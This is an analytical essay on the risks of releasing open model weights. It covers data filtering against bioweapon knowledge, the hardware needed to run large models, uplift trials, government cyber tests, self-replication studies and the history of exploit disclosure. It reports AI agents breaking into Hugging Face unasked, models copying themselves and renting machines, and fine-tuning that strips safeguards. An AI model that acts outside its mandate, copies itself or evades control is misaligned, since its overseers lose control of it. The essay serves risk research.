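In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford removed text about hazardous biology from a model's training data. Developers usually leave such text in and then teach the model to refuse, but fine-tuning undoes such safeguards within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights).

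Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms drawn from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90 percent of documents pass immediately because they contain at most one of the terms. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had caught, about 8 to 9 percent of them all.

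They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all of the data for one model and filtered versions for the others. To test the models' knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on these questions, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they discarded questions that models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version without the list of choices, in which they measured the probability the model gave each answer.

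In that version the filtered models scored at about chance, while their scores on other subjects did not fall noticeably. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, but the filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to break it. Fine-tuning on those articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

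This is impressive compared with earlier methods, but the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is getting good text to train on, since the question set and the papers that go with it cost more than $200,000 to assemble. They published their models' weights but, out of caution, withheld the text that the filter had removed, so in this case they considered the weights safer to release than the documents.

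The filter didn't help when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and gave it the text.

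So the protection that filtering gives a released model depends partly on how easily people can find the papers filtered out of its training data, and those papers are as permanent as the weights. O'Brien and colleagues answer that someone who can look up the information for a model could also read it without one, so the model may add little. Their experiment can't settle this, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. It shows that a filtered model can answer such questions from a text it is given, but not that it can explain a hard paper to someone who doesn't understand it.

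The study's models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained as chatbots. Its multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether anyone could use the answers in a laboratory. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Even so, the study is the most direct evidence that a developer can decide before release which parts of the scientific literature a model will contain.

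### A paper or a sample

Biologists have always treated a description of a pathogen differently from the pathogen. Anyone can download the genome of the 1918 virus, but the reconstructed virus is on the US list of select agents, and Resnik explains that the law controls who may possess or transfer anything on that list. The 2026 policy keeps the distinction. It prohibits designing a dangerous organism on a computer only if the work involves a country or institution on a government list, but it applies to any proposal that includes plans to make one. The White House has promised only a group to monitor how AI is changing biology. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) gives a reason to monitor this closely, since scientists have already used AI models to design new viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

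In some ways, model weights are more like a live sample than a paper. Somebody who receives a sample doesn't have to create the organism, just as somebody who downloads weights doesn't have to train the model. The contrast between Aum's harmless anthrax and the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 shows how important it is to have the right material. The FBI concluded that the sender was a biodefence researcher at an Army laboratory, who had both the skill and access to a deadly strain.

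| | Scientific paper | Pathogen sample | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Almost free | Takes a laboratory and some skill | Almost free |
| What the recipient still has to do | Make what the paper describes | Keep it alive and grow it | Find a computer that can run it |
| Collecting the copies again | Practically impossible | Governments have done it | Practically impossible |
| Spreading without anyone's decision | No | Yes, if it infects people | No, unless someone builds an agent that copies itself |

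In the third row, weights are worse than a sample. After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories worldwide to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only two declared collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Nobody could reduce the copies of a popular model this way. Weights have much of a sample's readiness for use, and they are as easy to copy as a paper.

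Model weights are unlike a smallpox sample because the sample is itself dangerous, whereas a language model only gives advice, and anyone who follows the advice meets the same difficulties that defeated people better equipped than most terrorists. For biology, then, defenders of open weights can fairly say that a model is closer to a paper. They would be wrong to add that science publishes everything and lives with the results, because biologists lock up their samples and the US government now refuses to pay for some of the experiments. Critics who compare weights to a pathogen need an example of a harmful task that a model can finish by itself, and they are most likely to find one that takes place inside a computer.

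## What it takes to use a released model, and whether it needs a user

Critics who call weights a working capability have to show that people can run a released model and use it to get results they would otherwise need skill in the task to achieve. Their case would be stronger if a model could keep working with nobody directing it. Much of the recent evidence concerns two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3's weights followed in July.

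### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a language model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in fast memory close to the processors. The memory needed is at least the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to its entry in NVIDIA's catalogue. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 1,488 GB. Quantizing them to 8 bits halves that, and quantizing to 4 bits halves it again, to 372 GB. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, so the 4-bit weights alone need at least five H100s.

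A running model needs more memory than this, because it also stores intermediate results for all the text it has read. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives minimums of 1,786 GB at 16 bits, 893 GB at 8 and 558 GB at 4. The 4-bit minimum is 50% larger than the simple calculation gives, partly because NVIDIA's 4-bit version keeps some of the weights at higher precision. A single machine with eight H200 processors has 1,128 GB, enough for the 8-bit version.

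Shrinking the weights can be useful even when they already fit. According to *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, the page for another 4-bit version, the space saved lets the same machine work with a million tokens of text at once instead of about half a million. The publisher reports no measurable loss of quality in its own tests.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot published them at about 4 bits each, but the files still take up 1.56 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits in one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 processors and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. The model divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need a different 16.

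| Model | Bits per weight | Space for the weights | 80 GB processors needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 744 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | about 4 | 1,561 GB | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mostly about 2 | 81 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4 | 15 GB | 1 |

The last two models in the table also fit on a laptop. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, identifies the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. It compares models by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In May 2024 the best was a Llama model that scored 10. In May 2026 Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47. These scores are for the full-precision models. According to the article, most 4-bit copies score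 one to three points lower, and the heavily compressed DeepSeek model loses slightly more.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that models running on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is now more than a year old. In *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), the founder of a company that works on local AI forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one such card in about 18 months. That would be a longer lag than Epoch estimated, since GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the best closed models when it came out.

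Both estimates are about new, smaller models that catch up with older, larger ones. They don't mean that GLM-5.2 itself will run on a gaming card. Anyone who wants to use its weights in 2030 will still need hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, unless someone finds a way to compress them much further without ruining them. That memory should get cheaper, so the number of people who can run a given set of weights will probably grow for as long as the software keeps working.

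### Renting the machine

Few people own a machine with eight data-centre processors, but many companies rent out such machines by the hour. Hyperstack, one of them, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in four machines the day after the weights came out, and described the job in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Twenty H100s would have held the weights, but the software has to divide the model into equal parts, and 32 was the only suitable number for processors of that size. Copying the files to the machines took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started.

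Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the processors, its price for spare capacity that it can take back when other customers need it. The company published the account to attract business, but prices elsewhere are similar. In November 2026, Spheron (2026) advertised spare capacity on eight B300s, enough to run Kimi K3, for $53.92 an hour. At that price, running the model continuously would cost about $39,000 a month. $100 million, less than the cost of developing a leading model, would pay for more than two centuries of use.

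Whoever rents the machines also has to set them up. vLLM provides a single command that starts GLM-5.2 but rates the job "advanced", and running Kimi K3 on four machines takes much more configuration. The work requires a competent system administrator, who doesn't need to understand how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 or why the model gives the answers it does.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has done the same thing. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented processors at 8 bits per weight, without needing help or permission from the developer, Z.ai. CAISI reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that the smaller format had not made the model noticeably worse.

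Most users don't even need to set up a machine, because hosting firms download open weights and sell access to them. On the day Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3, seven hosts were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosts. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Using an open model through a host takes no more skill than using a closed one.

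People who use a host lose the privacy of a downloaded copy, and the developer may gain some influence. Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with it before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot could therefore put pressure on the large hosts, but it has no practical way to stop someone who runs a private copy and ignores the licence.

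Saxe worries about that private copy in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that attackers used to hesitate to use the best models because the companies hosting them kept records, which could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, he writes, they can work unobserved on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere". One of his readers was less sure, commenting that large models are still difficult to deploy and that attackers who use a third-party host risk being monitored by it.

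The easiest way to use a large open model leaves records with somebody else, so people who need secrecy have to do more work, which is an obstacle for amateurs. But that work consists of paying for machines and administering them, which organised criminals and governments already know how to do. They could rent the machines under a false name or buy them. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but failed to produce a working biological weapon.

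### Novices in the laboratory

Someone who has a model running still has to use it to get something done. For biology, the best evidence comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from genetic material. About half could use language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

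Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). Nearly everyone in both groups failed, and a difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better off.

Because so few people finished, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole sequence. By a standard calculation, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results for the separate tasks and estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success somewhat less likely or much more likely.

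The results look different when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as those who could not. So models can give novices a lot of correct biology, but novices have difficulty using it with their hands. This fits what Collins and others found about tacit knowledge long before language models existed.

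Hong and colleagues tested help from language models in general, not from downloaded ones. Their result probably also applies to open models of the same period, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as high as the company's best closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It is less certain to apply to later models. No laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published, and newer models may give better advice, or interpret a photograph of a failed experiment well enough to find the fault. The novices might also have done better with more practice using the models.

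In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and with more relevant detail, than the US models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the assessment does not show whether they would help a novice get further in a laboratory or lead the novice to waste weeks on confidently stated mistakes.

### Tasks that finish inside a computer

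A model does much more of the work itself when the task is breaking into a computer, because an agent can run the commands it writes and read the results.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test given to GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels. The lowest is for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the highest is for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.

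At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the most capable closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5.

For the other kind of test, AISI builds simulated networks and has a model attack them from start to finish. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

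On this network GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking. AISI can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the one on narrow tasks, since it has fewer networks to test on.

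The attempts were cheap. AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' advertised prices. For narrow tasks, it compared each open model's cost per task with that of a closed model of similar ability, using only the tasks that both solved every time.

| Model | One 100-million-token attack on a simulated network | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
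| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |

AISI did not buy access to the open models from their developers, so its costs may have differed. Someone who rents a whole machine to run a private copy will pay more per token than these prices, unless they keep the machine busy.

Both AISI and CAISI note that people can cheaply remove the safeguards in released weights, but this was hardly necessary in their tests. The models' refusals barely hindered AISI's testing. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack.

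CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where a model receives 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the official fix for each, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available credit, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with restricted access. So a downloaded model can do some, but not most, of an expert's work against a major piece of software.

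The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-run company. AISI says they lack active defenders and most defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also begins with the model already inside the network. But AISI made only a limited effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. A determined attacker would adapt the tools and instructions to the model.

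Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports on polls of US adults that Epoch and Ipsos conducted in June and September 2026, a period covering most of GLM-5.2's first summer. The polls found no detectable increase in the share of people who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence against Saxe's prediction that hacking would change quickly once attackers had the model, because a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments, and a criminal group may take more than three months to adopt a new tool.

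### Why laboratories and computers give different answers

An agent that tries to break into a computer usually learns within seconds whether a command worked, and an error message may show why it failed. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out that the cells have died, and still not know the cause. The novice then has to work out whether the advice was wrong or was carried out badly, while the agent can rule out poor manual technique.

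Quick results also let people try many times. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price for a full attack on a simulated network, 50 attempts would cost about $60, and an attacker could run them all at the same time. If each attempt took a novice eight weeks in a laboratory, 50 in a row would take more than seven years.

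Real attempts aren't independent, so the example overstates the attacker's chances. A model that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail the same way next time, and a company that notices ten clumsy attacks may block the eleventh. An attacker can get around such blocking by trying each of many companies once, since criminals who want money often don't care which company it comes from.

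Quick results also help developers train a model through practice. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai prepared GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by having it work on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack succeeded and repeat the exercise millions of times. Training a model on laboratory work is far slower, although robots and automated laboratories may eventually narrow the gap.

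Tasks are better sorted by how much work remains after the model has produced its output than by whether they belong to biology or computing. Designing a protein is biology done on a computer, and a model may finish the design without help, but somebody still has to make the protein. Persuading an employee to reveal a password is part of many cyberattacks, and a model can do it by email.

Even when a model produces a working program, someone has to choose a target and recognise a useful result. AISI's tests give the model a sensible goal and a network that an expert has made sure can be attacked. A complete novice might aim a capable model at a system with no flaw it can find, or might succeed and not know what to do with the access. The tests are good evidence that a released model can replace much of an attacker's technical skill, but weaker evidence that a person with no skill could benefit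 from one.

### Attacks that run by themselves

A paper has no effect unless somebody reads it and acts on it. A person has to set a model's goal and start the agent, but the agent can then choose each command itself. On a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got through about a third of a 32-step attack this way, without further human input.

In August 2026 this seemed to have happened outside a test. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. If the attackers used a downloaded model, the attack would be an example of what critics have warned about.

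But an open-source agent does not necessarily run on an open-weight model. Plenty of open-source agent software works with any model, including closed ones that a company hosts. Axios gives the finding one sentence and does not name the model, say how much people directed the agents, or describe the damage they did. The incident is reasonable evidence that attackers now use freely available agent software against governments, but not yet that released weights made the attack possible.

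Somebody also wanted to attack Taiwan and set the agents to work. An automated attack like this needs a user to start it, if not to direct every step, so it is easier to compare with other dangerous tools than with something that acts entirely by itself. OpenAI's agents came closer to acting by themselves in July, when they broke into Hugging Face though nobody had asked them to, but their weights were not public.

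### Agents that copy themselves

The most extreme form of permanence would be a model that kept itself in use by making copies of itself and finding and paying for machines to run them. It would then keep running even if everyone who had wanted it lost interest. Researchers have tested parts of this process.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested two open-weight models in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024). They gave each model tools for running commands on a computer, told it to copy itself, and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten.

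In 2025 the group extended the work to 32 AI systems and reported that 11 of them could copy themselves. Some of the 11 used models with as few as 14 billion weights, which fit on a personal computer.

The task behind these numbers was fairly ordinary computer administration. The models had access to their own files and a machine capable of running them. They had to find the files, copy them and start a program, which took several steps and some recovery from errors, but nobody was trying to stop them and they didn't have to pay for anything. The experiments show that small open models can copy themselves under these conditions, but not that such a model could spread from one owner's machine to another's.

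AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader view, dividing the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. AISI tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering these parts. The best, a closed model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time, given ten attempts, in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest version of each group.

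The models could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long. Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of copying itself out of control, but that models were improving rapidly. By December 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of about 60 percent on its tests of this kind, up from about 5 percent in 2023. Its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro covered hacking but not self-copying.

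For a released model, one of the four parts, getting the weights, is already done. A closed model that was going to copy itself would first have to steal its own weights from the company that guards them, which is probably the hardest part if the company has good security. An agent running on GLM-5.2 can download its weights from Hugging Face. Open and closed models differ in this way because copies of released weights survive and people can get them.

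Money is a bigger obstacle. To keep Kimi K3 running on machines like Spheron's, an agent would have to earn about $54 an hour, day and night, and find new machines whenever the company took the cheap ones back. It could try to steal the computing power instead, but eight B300s are expensive, and their owner would probably notice they were in use. A person could remove much of this difficulty by opening an account, passing the identity check and paying the first bill. The model would then need a human accomplice only once, which is a much weaker safeguard than needing a user every day.

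Small models are easier to spread. A 15 GB file crosses a 100-megabit connection in 20 minutes and runs on a good laptop, whose owner may not realize it is there. The files for Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours over the same connection, and almost no machine they reached could run them. For now, the open models that are best at breaking into computers are also the hardest to hide on them, and smaller models are less likely to be able to break in. This protection will weaken if small models keep improving as quickly as they did between 2024 and 2026.

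## Exploit code, and what happens when the target can be repaired

People were publishing programs that break into computers long before language models could do it. Critics object that released weights can't be recalled and can be run by people who could never have made them, and both are true of exploit code. Most security researchers still defend publishing exploit code, so critics have to explain why weights deserve stricter treatment. But supporters of open weights can't simply adopt the researchers' practice, because researchers usually give the software's maker time to prepare a fix before they publish.

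The repair is normally a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the program's maker first and publishes after an agreed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to produce a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch.

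### Why researchers publish working attacks

In the 1990s many software companies ignored people who reported flaws, and some threatened to sue them. Researchers responded by posting full details, often with working code, on public mailing lists. Companies hated this, and in 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote that year's computer worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves.

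Disclosing a flaw pushes companies to fix it. Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. This supports publishing the flaw, though not necessarily a program that exploits it.

Working exploit code is also useful to defenders. Administrators can run it against their own servers to check that a patch has worked, and makers of security software study it to learn how to recognise an attack. Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testers, includes more than two thousand exploits. Researchers also say that withholding the code does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can work out the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

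### Four questions about a disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe turn these arguments into a framework that applies to any field. Their main questions are:

1. Would attackers have the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or getting it from one another?
2. Can attackers understand and apply what is published, and does it contain everything they need?
3. Does an effective fix exist?
4. How easily does the fix spread to everyone who needs it?

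Exploit code greatly increases the number of people who can use a finding but couldn't have made it, the group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone." They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the hackers' insult for people who run attacks that others wrote.

The answer to their second question therefore counts heavily against publishing exploit code, but the answers to the other three usually favour it. Software has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well know about a given flaw already. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks. A patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically.

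Other fields are less lucky, as Shevlane and Dafoe show with several examples.

| What someone publishes | Is there a fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change on a website's servers |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the master-key system | One building at a time |
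| A way to make a new virus | Perhaps a vaccine, though HIV still has none | One person at a time |
| A way to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | There is nothing to spread |

The master-key method is a real case from 2003. Locksmiths called the researcher who published it irresponsible. He had followed the custom of his own field, computer security, where disclosure was normal and repairs were easy, but landlords would have had to change the locks by hand.

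Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers risk making the same mistake. They describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis leaves out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, so it doesn't follow that researchers should withhold all of that work.

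They wrote in 2020, when the main worry about language models was fake text. Models that attack software came later, and companies can patch the software these models target. In this respect, the comparison with computer security suits today's models better than it suited GPT-2.

One part of the framework conflicts with the usual way of measuring marginal risk. Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out this excuse and have researchers ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Asking this guards against the build-up of small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues describe.

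### What attackers do after a disclosure

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec searched records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers. They looked for malicious files that used a known flaw and checked whether any had arrived before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that had been used this way, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

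After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. One would expect this if only a few people can discover a flaw but many can use it once someone else has described it.

The figure is a maximum and is easy to misread. Attackers had used some of these flaws against only a handful of targets, so even a modest criminal campaign would have multiplied the number of attacks enormously. The flaw, the patch and often the exploit code also become public at about the same time, so Bilge and Dumitras couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to the code. Their data covered attacks between 2008 and 2011 and came from customers who had agreed to share it (The Register, 2012). They also counted attacks, which can increase even while fewer of them succeed.

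Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham later tried to separate the effects by comparing flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they found that immediate full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Even so, an early attack does more damage than a late one, because fewer people have installed the patch.

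The evidence on exploit code itself is mixed. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied about 76,000 flaws disclosed between 2009 and 2018. Attackers had used only about 5 percent of them. Around half of the flaws that attackers used had public exploit code, and the researchers saw no clear relation between when that code was published and when attacks began. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, however, reported that early publication of exploit code gave attackers a head start of several weeks.

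Neither result establishes whether the code *causes* attacks, because researchers and criminals both look for serious flaws in popular programs and would often choose the same ones even if neither group read the other's work. The case for delaying publication is stronger than the case for never publishing, because disclosure most clearly affects when attacks happen.

### Faster attacks on new flaws, and steady attacks on old ones

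Attackers now exploit disclosed flaws sooner than they did when researchers settled on these customs. According to DeepStrike, a security testing company, Mandiant (Google's incident-response business) found that attackers took an average of five days to start using flaws disclosed in 2023. *The Collapse*, from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same interval, gives a median of 771 days for 2018, about six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024.

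Such figures exaggerate the change somewhat. Attackers have had years to exploit flaws from 2018 for the first time, and the late first attacks lengthen the median for that year. A flaw from 2024 that is first attacked in 2029 won't be included in the 2024 median until then. But a fall from two years to a few days is too large for this to explain fully.

Many attacks also begin before there is a patch. Mandiant found that 62 percent of the flaws attackers used in 2021–22 were zero-days, and about 70 percent in 2023, according to ProjectDiscovery, which sells tools for finding flaws. VulnCheck, another security company, found that about 32 percent of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 came under attack on or before the day of disclosure. The companies count different sets of flaws, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the share of such attacks fell. According to DeepStrike, Google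 counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Coordinated disclosure can't prevent these attacks, because the attacker found the flaw first. It can only avoid helping the much larger number of people who would copy them.

Old flaws remain useful to attackers for years. GreyNoise, a company that watches for attacks across the internet, reported in 2025 that 40 percent of the flaws it saw attackers use in 2024 were at least four years old. But the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand write in a joint report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), that attackers have the most success within two years of disclosure, after which a flaw becomes less useful. The two findings are compatible because an attacker who tries an old exploit on a million machines may fail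 on nearly all of them and still find it worthwhile.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue shows how much damage one exploit can do after a patch exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to exploit a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the owner clicking on anything.

Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. On May 12, someone released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted people's files and demanded money to restore them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

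Windows users therefore had a month to install the patch before the exploit leaked, and almost two months before the worm spread, but many didn't install it. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and the National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

The hardest part of WannaCry came from the NSA, and the people behind the worm made mistakes with the rest. It tried to contact a web address before spreading, and a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped that version by registering the address. NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine by Russian military hackers, followed in June, spread worldwide and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Like WannaCry, it used EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords to reach patched machines.

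By then nobody could have withdrawn the exploit. Researchers had added a version to Metasploit in May, and anyone can still download it. The number of computers on which it worked did fall, but not to zero. In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, TechCrunch reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, showed as many as 1.7 million machines still vulnerable. Shodan finds only machines reachable from the internet, so it would have missed others inside company networks. Some will probably never get the patch, because they run a hospital scanner or a factory line whose maker no longer updates it.

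As a hypothetical example of this decline, suppose 5 percent of machines are never patched and the number of unpatched machines among the rest halves every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is 0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−*t*/30).

| Days since the patch | Share of machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 14 | 74% |
| 30 | 53% |
| 90 | 17% |
| 365 | 5% |

Attackers who get the exploit on the day of the patch can use it on every machine. If they get it 90 days later, they can use it on about a sixth of the machines. The last 5 percent stay vulnerable however long the delay. Copies of the exploit last forever in either case, but their effect shrinks quickly at first and then hardly at all.

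### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Researchers disagree most about publishing exploit code early in this decline. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft patched a group of flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Chinese hackers were already using the main one, which researchers named ProxyLogon, and other groups soon began using it too. On March 10 a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted exploit code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that attackers were using the flaw.

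Many researchers accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, because the site hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. Others thought the removal was right, because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched and a working attack would have been of more immediate use to criminals than to the administrators rushing to install the patch.

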